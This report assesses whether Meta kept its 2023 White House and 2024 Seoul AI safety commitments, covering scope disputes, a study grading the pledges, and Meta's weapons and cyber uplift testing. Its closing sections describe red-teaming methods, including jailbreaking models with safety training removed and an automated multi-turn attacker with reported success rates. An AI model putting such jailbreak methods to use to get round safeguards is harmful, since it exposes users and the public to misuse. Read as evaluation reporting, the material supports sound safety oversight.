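# Did Meta Keep Its 2023 White House and 2024 Seoul AI Safety Commitments?

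## What did Meta promise, and which of its models are covered?

Meta Platforms, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, is also a large AI developer. From 2023 to 2025 it published its main AI models, the Llama series, for anyone to download. In 2026 it moved to a new series called Muse, which it runs on its own servers and does not offer for download. Meta also made two sets of voluntary safety promises to governments. It signed eight commitments at the White House in July 2023, and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. Both texts are short and loosely worded, and much of the argument over whether Meta kept its promises is about which models they cover.

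### The White House commitments

President Biden brought seven companies to the White House on 21 July 2023. The fact sheet for the day, the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), names them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The full text of their agreement, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, consists of eight pledges. In brief, the companies promised to:

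1. red-team their models, using their own testers and outside ones, for misuse, societal risks and national security dangers;
2. work toward sharing information about risks with other companies and with governments;
3. invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards for "proprietary and unreleased model weights";
4. give outsiders an incentive to find and report flaws;
5. build ways for people to tell whether sound or images come from AI, such as watermarks;
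6. publish reports on what their models can do, where they fall short and what they are suitable for;
7. prioritise research on societal risks, including bias and threats to privacy;
8. develop AI that helps with large problems such as climate change and cancer.

A paragraph of detail follows each pledge and contains most of what an outsider could check. Under the first pledge, testers must give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, models that use tools or control physical systems, models that could copy themselves, and bias. Under the third, a company restricts access to weights to staff whose jobs require it and runs a programme to detect insider threats. Under the fourth, a company can either set up bounties, contests or prizes for AI flaws or add AI to an existing bug bounty. The sixth calls for each report to include the results of safety evaluations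 and adversarial tests. For some of the other pledges, the detail hardly goes beyond the headline, and it is difficult to think of conduct that would clearly break the eighth.

### The Seoul commitments

Ten months later, Meta signed a second set of commitments. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists sixteen companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, and more joined before February 2025. The document has eight numbered paragraphs under three "outcomes".

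The first outcome is that companies identify, assess and manage risks. Paragraph I commits them to assess a model's risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. Paragraph II commits them to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, explain how they chose those thresholds, and check how close each model comes. Paragraph III commits them to describe the safeguards that will keep risk below the thresholds. Paragraph IV covers models that reach a threshold despite these safeguards. It contains the strongest promise in either text, which is that in the extreme a company will not develop or deploy the model at all. Paragraph V commits companies to keep improving their ability to do all of this.

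The second outcome, accountability, contains only paragraph VI, in which companies promise to follow paragraphs I to V and to assign people and money to doing so. The third outcome is transparency. In paragraph VII, companies promise to tell the public how they are carrying out their other commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit. In paragraph VIII, they promise to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in checking their work.

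Unlike the White House text, the Seoul text includes a deliverable with a deadline. Each company had to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next AI summit, which France hosted in Paris in February 2025. In the preamble, the companies also affirm that they will follow current best practices on frontier AI. The practices listed there cover the same eight subjects as the White House pledges, in the same order. Meta therefore made commitments on those eight subjects twice, the second time under a different definition of which models are covered.

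Neither the White House commitments nor the Seoul commitments set up a body to monitor the companies or a penalty for failing to comply. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) identify the lack of a monitor as a basic design flaw of the 2023 pledges. They also note that voluntary measures in general carry no penalties, so a company can claim to take part without changing anything. The Seoul commitments rely on the companies' own governance and on public disclosure. For its article *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry whether voluntary rules were enough and when it would push for mandatory ones. The ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

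### Weights, releases, red-teaming and uplift

An AI model of this kind is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer adjusts during training until the model produces useful output. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model or retrain it. The White House fact sheet describes weights as the most essential part of an AI system and says companies should release them only intentionally and after considering security risks.

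That wording allows a developer to release model weights, as Meta did with Llama. In an open release, anyone can download the weights. Users benefit greatly because they can study the model, adapt it and run it without sending data to the developer. But the developer cannot recall copies, see how people use them or stop anyone from training the safeguards away. In a closed release, people can use the model only through the developer's products or servers, so the developer can filter requests, ban users and patch mistakes. Meta's Frontier AI Framework (2025), the safety framework it wrote for Seoul, also describes a middle option, release to a small group of trusted partners.

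Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model cause or assist harm, in order to find its weaknesses. A red-teamer might pose as a student and try to coax out instructions for growing a pathogen. A successful attempt shows that the model will answer, but not whether the answer would help someone who already has a search engine. To find that out, testers measure uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's ability to do a harmful task compared with the resources they already have. In an uplift study as Meta defines it, one group works on the task with the new model, and a control group works with textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. The control group does better as existing models improve, so a new model can show little uplift even if it is much more dangerous than anything from two years before.

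### Meta's main models

Six releases matter for the record:

- 18 July 2023: Llama 2, open, in sizes up to 70 billion parameters (a parameter is a single weight).
- 23 July 2024: Llama 3.1 405B, open, with 405 billion parameters.
- 5 April 2025: Llama 4, open, in two versions named Scout and Maverick.
- 8 April 2026: Muse Spark, closed.
- 9 July 2026: Muse Spark 1.1, closed.
- 12 October 2026: Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, closed.

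Meta released Llama 2 three days before the White House ceremony, going by the release date in Longterm Wiki's *Llama 4 Maverick*. Alongside Llama 4, Meta described a third, much larger version, Behemoth, with nearly 2 trillion parameters. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* noted that Behemoth had no release date. Meta changed strategy during the year-long gap before Muse Spark. Weiss (2026), in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*, traces the turn away from open models to 2025, when Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and put its founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of Meta's AI work.

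### Which models do the promises cover?

Where the White House commitments mention particular models, they apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". No Meta model is among the examples of that frontier, which are OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2.

Within days, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine advised in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) that the pledges would apply only to the next generation of models. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), a Washington think tank, also pointed out that they did not cover any system as capable as GPT-4 or less capable.

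The line restricts only the five of the eight pledges that refer to models or systems "in scope" or "within scope": red-teaming, weight security, outside reporting of flaws, watermarking and public reports. The other three (information sharing, research on societal risks, and AI for society's challenges) have no such limit. If a company never releases a model that beats the whole industry, the five restricted pledges, which include nearly everything specific enough to check, have almost nothing to apply to. A few parts of them would still apply, such as a general promise under the first pledge to advance safety research.

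Whether Meta ever released such a model depends largely on the word "current". If it means current on the day of signing, the threshold stays fixed at GPT-4 and its contemporaries. If it means current whenever a new model comes out, the threshold rises with every rival's release. The text does not settle which is meant. The law firm's phrase "next generation" and the list of named models fit the fixed threshold a little better. The moving threshold is the stricter test and fits the words "industry frontier" more naturally.

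Llama 2 fails both because it came out before the signing and was well behind GPT-4. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) reported "a large gap" between the two models. Llama 2 scored 68.9 against GPT-4's 86.4 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 29.9 against 67.0 on a code-writing test.

Llama 3.1 405B is the hard case. It is in scope on the fixed bar. In the comparison Meta published in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it beat a January 2024 version of GPT-4 on 14 of 16 benchmarks, tied on one and lost on one. The result is much closer on the moving bar, because by then the leading rivals were OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Llama beat GPT-4o on 9 of the 16 benchmarks. It beat Claude on 8 of the 15 that have a Claude score, and tied on one. Counting wins is a crude way to judge "overall more powerful", since a lead of 0.2 points on an easy test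 counts as much as a deficit of 8 points on a hard science exam. Meta's researchers wrote only that the model was close to matching the state of the art. In *Llama 3.1-405B*, Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one score, ranks the model second among the 67 it tracked at the time, two points behind an Anthropic model from the month before. That ranking puts Llama just outside the strict scope.

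The next three releases did not come as near. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* puts that model 15th of 101 at its release. Muse Spark did better. In Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026), the benchmarking firm scored it at 52 on its general index, behind only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. By July the leaders had moved on: Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) has the update at 51 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 60. (Scores from different months are not comparable. The original Muse Spark, which had 52 points in April, has 43 in the July article.)

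Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes the October release as "a frontier model" with state-of-the-art results in areas such as memory, coding and agents (AI that carries out tasks on a user's behalf). Leading in some areas does not make a model more powerful overall, so by Meta's own description, Muse Wonder also falls outside the strict scope.

On the strictest reading, none of the six releases was in scope, and five of the eight pledges never applied to any of them. On the fixed-bar reading, every release after Llama 2 was in scope. For image generators, the fixed bar is DALL-E 2, a 2022 system. Muse Image, which Meta released in July 2026, surely exceeds it, so the watermarking pledge applies on that reading.

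In September 2023, two months after Meta signed, eight more companies, including Adobe, IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined under a version with a different scope. That version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), determines whether a new model is covered by comparing it with the company's own most advanced one. The White House probably changed the scope because several of the newcomers were nowhere near the frontier and would have had almost no duties under the July version. The September text has a far wider scope but is softer elsewhere. For instance, red-teamers need to look at the listed dangers only "where relevant" to the model. Each of Meta's five releases after Llama 2 improved on Meta's previous best, so the September version would have covered them all. However, Meta signed the July version, and the White House presented September's as a second round for other companies.

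The Seoul definition is between the two. It covers highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The word "match" matters a lot for Meta, which has spent most of this period close behind the leaders. Llama 3.1 405B qualifies by both Meta's own account and Epoch AI's ranking. Digital Trends' *Meta unveils Llama 3.1, its biggest and best open source model yet* quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, calling Llama 3 "competitive with the most advanced models and leading in some areas", and conceding that Llama 2 had been behind the frontier. Muse Spark probably qualifies too, since Artificial Analysis judged that it essentially closed the gap. Llama 4 probably does not, at least on independent measures. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) called Scout the best multimodal model in the world "in its class", meaning among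 models of similar size.

| Release | Beat every rival at release (July 2023, moving bar) | Beat the leaders of July 2023 (fixed bar) | Beat Meta's previous best (September 2023 wording) | Matched the most advanced (Seoul) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | No | No | Yes, but came before the text | No, and came before the text |
| Llama 3.1 405B | No, narrowly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 4 | No | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
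| Muse Spark | No | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | No | Yes | Yes | Arguable |
| Muse Wonder | No | Yes | Yes | By Meta's description, yes |

Because the Seoul preamble repeats the eight White House subjects, the strict reading of the 2023 text gives Meta little protection after May 2024. From then on, the promises on red-teaming, weight security, outside reporting and the other subjects covered any Meta model that matched the leading models, even if it surpassed none of them. These renewed promises are vaguer, because the preamble names the subjects without the detail. The duty to publish a safety framework applied whether or not Meta had a frontier model.

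Meta's own framework is inconsistent about which models it covers. Its scope section follows the Seoul commitments and covers Meta's forthcoming most advanced models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the best models, but its glossary defines frontier AI as only models that "exceed" them. Under the glossary definition, a model level with its best rival is not frontier AI, and Muse Spark, which ranked fourth at its launch, would have been outside Meta's safety process. The scope section deserves more weight because it cites the Seoul commitments by name, while the glossary is included only "to aid understanding". The inconsistency may well be a drafting error, but Meta could still cite the glossary if it wanted the narrower meaning. The word "forthcoming" in the scope section also excludes every model Meta released before February 2025, including Llama 3.1 405B.

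### Do the promises still hold?

The Seoul text has no end date, but companies may change their approach if they do so publicly and give reasons. In the White House text, the companies "intend" the pledges to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force".

Wang and colleagues note that the pledges outlasted the Biden administration's binding executive order on AI, which the next administration rescinded. Since then, three laws have addressed similar enough subjects to raise the question of whether the pledges still stand.

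California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and places heavier duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights. With each new frontier model, they must publish a report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risks and the role of outside evaluators. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not retaliate against whistleblowers. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. The law probably applies to Meta now, and Meta's revenue is far above $500 million. Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25 operations, was well under the computing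 threshold, but Meta trained Muse Wonder at a gigawatt-scale data centre, which could pass 10^26 operations within weeks.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that made it resemble SB 53, though its deadline for reporting incidents is shorter, at 72 hours. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it cannot have ended any of Meta's commitments yet.

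The European Union's AI Act is the most demanding of the three. Its rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer must test it adversarially, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with nearly four times that many operations, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market in August 2025. Meta declined to sign the Commission's code of practice, which developers can use to show compliance, but the Act still applies to any model Meta puts on the European market.

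The Californian and European laws both use training computation to decide which models they cover, so, unlike the White House commitments, they don't exempt a company's models for being less powerful than the leader's. These laws have arguably triggered the exit clause in the commitments, because the clause does not specify whose regulations count and because the core 2023 pledges on red-teaming, weight security and reporting now have counterparts in law.

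The stronger case is that the pledges have not lapsed. The July 2023 fact sheet refers to an executive order and bipartisan legislation, which suggests the clause means federal rules, and Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI. The two laws also cover only part of what was pledged. SB 53 requires developers to describe their testing and security but sets no standard for either. Neither law requires companies to reward outsiders for reporting flaws, share safety information with competitors, or work on society's greatest challenges. If the clause is applied to each pledge separately, one could argue that a few of the eight have lapsed, but it would be hard to argue that all of them have.

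The answer makes no difference for most of Meta's record, because Meta had released every Llama model on the list by August 2025, the earliest possible date for the exit. The exit could apply only to the Muse models, and either the promise or a law on much the same subject applies to those.

### Four verdicts

This report gives each promise one of four verdicts. "Met" means public evidence shows that Meta did what the promise's wording requires. "Missed" means public evidence shows that Meta did not do so, or did not do so by the deadline. "Reinterpreted" means Meta acted on its own reading of the promise, which the wording permits but which removes much of the expected effect, usually to leave room for open release. "Unverifiable" means public evidence does not show whether Meta kept or broke the promise.

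This report assesses the White House pledges using Meta's flagship model of the time, as Wang and colleagues did. Applying the pledges' scope limit strictly would settle most of the questions before any evidence was examined, so the report instead notes the limit alongside a verdict as a possible excuse.

Whether Meta's silence breaks a promise depends on what it promised. Wang and colleagues point out that a company may be keeping a pledge without publishing proof, and that the companies generally did not promise to publish any outside the sixth White House pledge. If Meta has said nothing about its insider-threat programme, the verdict on that point is unverifiable. If it releases a major model without reporting its safety tests, it has broken its promise to report them. Silence breaches more of the promises made in Seoul, because paragraph VII makes public disclosure the default, with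 exceptions.

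## How did Meta score in the study that graded every White House pledge?

Meta earned 20 of 30 points, or 66.7%, in the first study to grade companies on all eight White House pledges. Wang and colleagues, four researchers from Brown, Harvard and Stanford, published it in August 2025. It covers all 16 signatories, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. Meta tied with Amazon for fifth place, behind OpenAI (25 points), Anthropic (24), Google (23) and Microsoft (22). The average was 16 points, and Apple came last with 4.

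Meta's result looks weaker when compared with those of the other six companies that signed on the same day. Only Inflection, a far smaller company that scored 11 points, did worse than Meta and Amazon.

### How the researchers graded the companies

The White House never defined what would count as keeping a pledge, so the researchers turned 30 phrases from the text into yes-or-no questions, each with written criteria. The seventh pledge, for example, became four questions, about trust and safety teams, safety research, privacy and protecting children. A company got a point only if its own published material showed that it met the criteria, so leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count. The researchers thought this was fairer because each company could control its score by deciding what to publish.

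The researchers collected documents by hand, then used Perplexity, an AI search service, to look for anything they had missed on each of the 480 combinations of company and question. The cut-off was 31 December 2024, about 17 months after Meta signed, so the score leaves out Meta's safety framework, Llama 4 and all the Muse models. For questions about a particular model, the researchers looked at each company's flagship, which for Meta was Llama 3.3, an open model released that month.

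Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The researchers call this substantial agreement, which seems a little generous because companies received a point in about half of all cases, so two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time. If Meta was typical, the two scorers initially disagreed on about seven of its 30 scores. Only two points separate Meta from Microsoft, so Meta's exact rank doesn't mean much.

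The total also gives more weight to pledges that happened to produce more questions. Public reporting has seven questions and outside reporting of flaws has two, so public reporting counts three and a half times as much. Weighting every pledge equally would make little difference to Meta, which would score 63% and still come fifth, just ahead of Amazon.

### Where Meta lost ten points

Meta got every point on watermarking and none on weight security. Its other seven losses fall under six different pledges. The table gives the researchers' reason for each zero and the number of companies that did earn the point. (A model card is a short document in which a developer describes a model.)

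| Pledge | What the question asked for | Why Meta got no point | Companies that earned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Tests in every danger area on the list | No evidence of tests for self-replication, or for tool use and interaction with other systems | 2 |
| Information sharing | A lasting channel for giving governments non-public information | No evidence of one, apart from sales to the federal government | 2 |
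| Weight security | Security measures specific to weights | Meta described none for Llama | 4 |
| Weight security | A programme to detect insider threats | Meta stated an intention but gave no evidence of acting on it | 1 |
| Weight security | Access only for staff who need it | The researchers repeat the reason for insider threats | 3 |
| Outside reporting of flaws | A separate bounty, contest or prize for AI | Meta had only its existing bug bounty | 4 |
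| Public reporting | The model's effects on risks such as bias | The Llama 3.3 model card does not cover them | 7 |
| Public reporting | Results of adversarial tests | The card describes the methods but not the results | 5 |
| Research on societal risks | A trust and safety team with resources and authority | Evidence only of teams that build safety tools | 2 |
| Society's challenges | Helping citizens understand AI | Meta's public forum on chatbots collected opinions but did not teach | 0 |

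The counts for weight security leave out Palantir. The researchers did not regard it as a frontier developer and gave it all three points by default.

Since a zero means only that the researchers found no sufficient public evidence, each of the ten needs weighing separately.

The pledge lets companies either set up a separate bounty or add AI to an existing programme. Meta got the point for the second option, so its zero for the first is not evidence of any failure. The researchers scored the options as two questions, which took a point from Meta for something it had not promised to do. Google, Amazon and Adobe lost a point in the same way. Meta's zero for helping citizens understand AI also reveals little about the company, since no company met the criteria.

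The two zeros on public reporting are more damaging because the sixth pledge is a promise to publish. If Meta's reports do not contain the results of its adversarial tests, Meta has not done what it pledged, however thorough the tests were. But the researchers mention only the Llama 3.3 model card in their explanations. Meta had published a much longer paper on the Llama 3 series five months earlier, and a grader who considered it might have awarded one or both points.

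Meta's zero for red-teaming is also partly justified, because the pledge's list of things to test for includes both self-replication and tool use. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for everything on that list.

Meta and the researchers disagree about what the information-sharing pledge means. Meta said in a published statement that it shared information by publishing material on its models' capabilities and limitations. The researchers credited that material under public reporting, but they required information sharing to go beyond public material. Their interpretation seems better, because the White House text has a separate pledge for public reports. Still, the text only commits companies to "work toward" sharing, and Meta could have shared information with officials privately without leaving a public trace.

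### The zeros on weight security

Meta was the only member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, to score zero on weight security. The other five members (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon) each got one or two of the three points. Meta ranks behind Microsoft only because of this pledge. Without it, both companies would have 20 points out of 27.

These three zeros are weak evidence that Meta guards its weights badly. Meta never promised to publish its security arrangements, and a company has good reasons to keep them secret. The researchers accept this, but they argue that Meta could probably have revealed more without harm, because at least one company revealed enough to earn the point on each of the three questions. That is a fair criticism of Meta's openness.

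The pledge to secure model weights covers only proprietary and unreleased weights, so it applies to an open model mainly before release. That also makes it a little odd to ask how Meta secures the weights of Llama 3.3, which anyone can download. Where other pledges did not fit a company's business, the researchers awarded the points by default. Anthropic, for instance, got all four watermarking points because it made no audio or image models. The researchers were probably right not to do the same for Meta, since every open model is unreleased for a while and some models are never released.

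The paper consistently gives Meta zero on this pledge, but its figures for other companies conflict. In the version published at the AIES conference, Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. The full version also contains both figures, but its table of scores supports 22.9%, or 11 of 48 possible points. Without Palantir's three default points, the total would be 8 of 48, or 17%, so the lower figure is probably left over from an earlier round of scoring in which Palantir had zero. That would also explain why the paper counts Palantir among eleven companies that scored zero, when its table shows ten.

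### What Meta's 20 points are worth

Meta's points need to be interpreted as carefully as its zeros. Where a pledge was vaguely worded, the researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company was also doing something that worked against the pledge. They give the example of Meta's point for protecting children, which it earned by working with Thorn, a charity that fights child sexual abuse, and with the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. But they note that end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

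Meta earned three more points for belonging to two organisations. It was a member of the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, as were all 16 companies, and it joined the Frontier Model Forum in May 2024, ten months after signing the pledges. These memberships account for all of its points on information sharing. The researchers awarded the points because the Forum exists to pass information between companies, and they cite no specific risk that Meta reported to anyone.

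Two points rest on work that Meta had announced before the pledges existed. One is for a partnership with Carnegie Mellon University on AI and climate change, and the other is for a free course on deep learning that Meta built with Georgia Tech. The sources for both date from 2022. They may well show that Meta does what the eighth pledge describes, but they can't show that the pledge changed anything. (Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, lost the education point because its courses were for people with a technical background. It is hard to see why a course on deep learning is different.)

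The researchers were not always consistent in how they scored statements of intent. They gave Meta no points for its stated plan for an insider-threat programme, but gave it a watermarking point because it "mentions building tools" to identify AI-generated images.

Llama 3.3 may also be outside the pledges' scope. The researchers chose flagship models partly because of the scope wording in the White House text of September 2023, which Meta did not sign. On the strictest reading of the July text, seven of Meta's ten zeros would not count. The other three are for sharing with governments, empowering trust and safety teams, and helping citizens understand AI.

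### Earlier checks by journalists

Around the first anniversary of the pledges, Heikkila (2024) asked the seven original signers about each commitment for *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* in MIT Technology Review. Meta and five others replied, and Inflection did not. Heikkila found progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less on information sharing, outside reporting of flaws and public reporting. Wang and colleagues say their results largely agree with the article, but Meta's scores match it only loosely. Meta scored 71% on public reporting and 75% on information sharing, with the latter score coming entirely from its memberships.

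Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* relied on short replies from the companies, while the later study relied on public documents. However, a company may admit something in a reply that it would never publish. The article drew on the work of Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies' safety efforts. He said that Meta and Microsoft did not appear to test whether their models could replicate themselves. A Meta spokesperson confirmed that the company did not test for this specifically, but said it did assess its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks autonomously, which could be seen as a precursor. This is a partial answer at best, since hacking is only one of the skills a model would need to copy itself and keep running. The reply also makes Meta's zero for red-teaming much firmer, because Meta has now confirmed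 a gap in its self-replication testing that was previously suggested only by a lack of evidence.

Stein-Perlman also told Transformer that Meta's bug bounty technically met the commitment but excluded jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and cases where a model helps with misuse. Meta could still earn its point because the study's criteria only required a company to extend its bounty to AI systems in some way.

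In November 2024 the original signers gave another round of updates to the regulatory news service MLex. *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players* (Miller, 2024) reports that all of them said they tested their latest systems internally and externally before release. Much of the rest of Meta's update was about openness. It cited the safety tools it gives developers, such as Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard, its published research, and a partnership with the US State Department that it said would help expand open-source AI abroad. None of this would have recovered the points Meta lost on sharing information with governments or on securing model weights.

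Officials were more satisfied than the researchers later were. Miller quotes Ben Buchanan, President Biden's adviser on AI, as saying in September 2024 that the companies had "lived up to" their promise to publish a model card or similar report, including test results, with each major new system. Llama 3.3 came out three months later with a model card, but according to the researchers, the card lacked the results of the adversarial tests.

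The same article includes evidence excluded by the study's rules. David Evan Harris, who worked on Meta's Civic Integrity and Responsible AI teams from 2018 to 2023, told a Senate committee in the autumn of 2024 that neither team still existed. Meta may have moved the work elsewhere in the company, so his testimony does not settle whether its trust and safety staff had enough resources and authority. But it suggests that Meta's score of zero on that point reflects more than a lack of published information.

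## Did Meta test its models for the dangers it listed, with outside testers?

Meta says it tested every main model from Llama 2 to Muse Spark 1.1 for dangerous uses, but until 2026 it published too little for anyone else to judge most of the results.

The first White House pledge lists dangers in five areas: weapons (biological, chemical and radiological), hacking, tool use and control of physical systems, self-copying, and societal risks such as bias. Neither that pledge nor the Seoul preamble specifies how much of the testing outsiders must do.

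### Llama 2: many testers, few results

In October 2023, before the UK's AI Safety Summit, Meta (2023) described how it had tested Llama 2. The red-teamers were employees, contract workers and staff of outside vendors. They tried to get help with criminal planning, human trafficking and controlled substances, among other things, using tricks such as hypothetical questions, misspelt requests and long conversations. The Llama 2 paper reports that more than 350 people took part and that, on the smallest model, the number of prompts that drew a forbidden answer fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per tester per hour over several rounds.

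Meta's account of the weapons tests is much less detailed. Meta said it had specifically tested whether its models could help produce nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and that the findings "were marginal and were mitigated". It did not describe the tasks, give scores or say whether outsiders took part. A marginal result is plausible for a model so far behind GPT-4. But "mitigated" is not very reassuring for an open model, because users can train the safeguards away. Results for the model without safeguards would have been more useful.

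The largest outside test was in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, where more than 2,500 people attacked models from Meta and several other companies. Llama 2 had been available for download since July, so the findings could help Meta with later models but could not change the copies people already had.

The Llama 2 paper includes results on societal risks from public benchmarks for toxicity and bias. Meta did not mention any test of dangerous tool use, control of physical systems or self-copying in its account to the summit.

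### Llama 3.1 405B: did the model help people plan attacks?

For its next big open release, Meta ran uplift studies with human participants and described them in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*.

In the chemical and biological study, teams of two had six hours to write a plan for a fictitious attack. Some participants had no relevant training, and others had moderate scientific or operational experience. The control teams could use only the internet. The other teams also had a Llama 3 model with web search, the ability to run code, and a library of hundreds of relevant scientific papers. Experts in biology, chemistry and operational planning scored each plan on qualities such as scientific accuracy, detail, avoidance of detection and likelihood of success.

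Meta found no significant uplift from Llama 3, either overall or when it looked separately at the 70B and 405B models and at chemical and biological scenarios. It concluded that releasing the models carried a low risk of making chemical or biological attacks more likely.

This is better evidence than the single phrase about Llama 2. But Meta reported the result without the teams' scores or margins of error. "No significant uplift" may mean that the model made almost no difference, or that the study was too small to detect a moderate one. The participants also had only six hours, while a real attacker could work with a downloaded model for months and retrain it.

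The cyber study had 62 participants, all Meta employees, half of them experts in offensive security and half novices. Each first attempted a hacking challenge using only the internet, then a different challenge of similar difficulty using both the internet and Llama 3.1 405B. Meta found no significant uplift for either group. Since everyone used the model second, practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison. Employees of a technology company are also an unusual sample of novices.

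Meta also tested whether the model could carry out a ransomware attack by itself on a practice network. The model was good at mapping the network and moderately good at spotting weaknesses, but every attempt to exploit them failed. In another test, the 405B model complied with 10.4% of requests to abuse an attached program that runs code.

The uplift study did not cover radiological weapons, and Meta confirmed to Transformer that it ran no specific test of self-copying. The paper reports how often the model broke content rules on subjects including hate speech, which covers part of the societal area. It does not name any outside organisation that tested the model for the listed dangers.

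### Llama 4: tests without results

Meta published much less about Llama 4. According to the model card, Meta used "expert-designed" and other evaluations to assess whether the models could help people plan or carry out chemical or biological attacks. The card includes neither the results nor Meta's conclusions from them.

The card gives a conclusion on hacking but no scores. Meta identified the abilities a model would need for a catastrophic cyberattack, tested for them, and found that Llama 4 did not plausibly enable one. The card names no outside testers. Meta's launch article gave some figures on political bias, including a fall in refusals on debated political and social topics from 7% with Llama 3.3 to below 2% with Llama 4. These figures cover only a small part of the societal area.

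A year later, Meta published a few biology scores for Llama 4 Maverick in its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, where charts compare the model with Muse Spark. Maverick scored 85.9% on a multiple-choice test of biological knowledge relevant to weapons, close to Muse Spark's 88.4%. On a harder test of troubleshooting virology experiments, Maverick scored 26.1% and Muse Spark scored 49.7%. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on that test, according to its developers.

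These scores show that the missing results were worth publishing. Meta had released a model that scored around expert level in virology, and it told the public only that its biological tests had taken place. The scores do not show that Llama 4 could help someone build a weapon, since the tests also cover legitimate laboratory skills.

### Muse Spark and weapons

The report on Muse Spark is more than 150 pages long and gives results from dozens of tests. Meta ran the chemical and biological tests with support from the consultancies Deloitte, Faculty and Frontier Design and from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

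The most direct evidence comes from 44 tasks that Meta and Faculty designed around steps where a real attacker would probably get stuck. Fifteen tasks covered chemical threats, 16 covered biological threats and 13 covered carrying out an attack. Meta used a version of the model without most of its safety training, jailbroke it to overcome the remaining refusals, and had another AI model grade the answers using experts' marking schemes. Answers that earned at least half the points counted as possibly enabling.

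| Tasks | Muse Spark | Best open model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 10 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Biological threats | 8 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Carrying out an attack | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 |

Meta concluded that it could not rule out that Muse Spark, without safeguards, would substantially contribute to a catastrophic attack. A separate group of consultants reviewed some of the tasks and answers and broadly agreed.

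The scores are rough. Experts disagreed about which errors would ruin an attack, so Meta left those errors out of the scoring. The AI grader was also the open model in the comparison, so it graded its own answers. But the models had no internet access or other tools, and Meta expects they would do better with them.

The 2026 testing was not an uplift study like the one in 2024, so it is hard to say how much more dangerous Muse Spark is than Llama 3.1. But Meta treated uncertainty more cautiously in 2026. It took high scores as a reason for safeguards without first showing that they would translate into real attacks, whereas in 2024 it had taken a failure to find significant uplift as a sign of low risk.

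Meta then tested the safeguards in its assistant, Meta AI, which runs on Muse Spark. The assistant refused 98% of dangerous requests on a biosecurity benchmark, compared with about 95% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 75% for GPT-5.4. It still refused at least 92% when Meta added standard jailbreaks.

Those jailbreaks were fixed templates. Meta also built an AI attacker that changes its approach over several turns, and tried it on 202 harmful requests of many kinds. By the end, attacks had succeeded on 44.6% of the requests with the bare model and 52% with the finished assistant. The assistant did worse because its product instructions made it more willing to comply. Its figure had been 63% before Meta rewrote some of those instructions. The requests were not specifically about weapons, so the results do not contradict the high refusal rates, but they show that a determined user could get around the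 safeguards in other areas.

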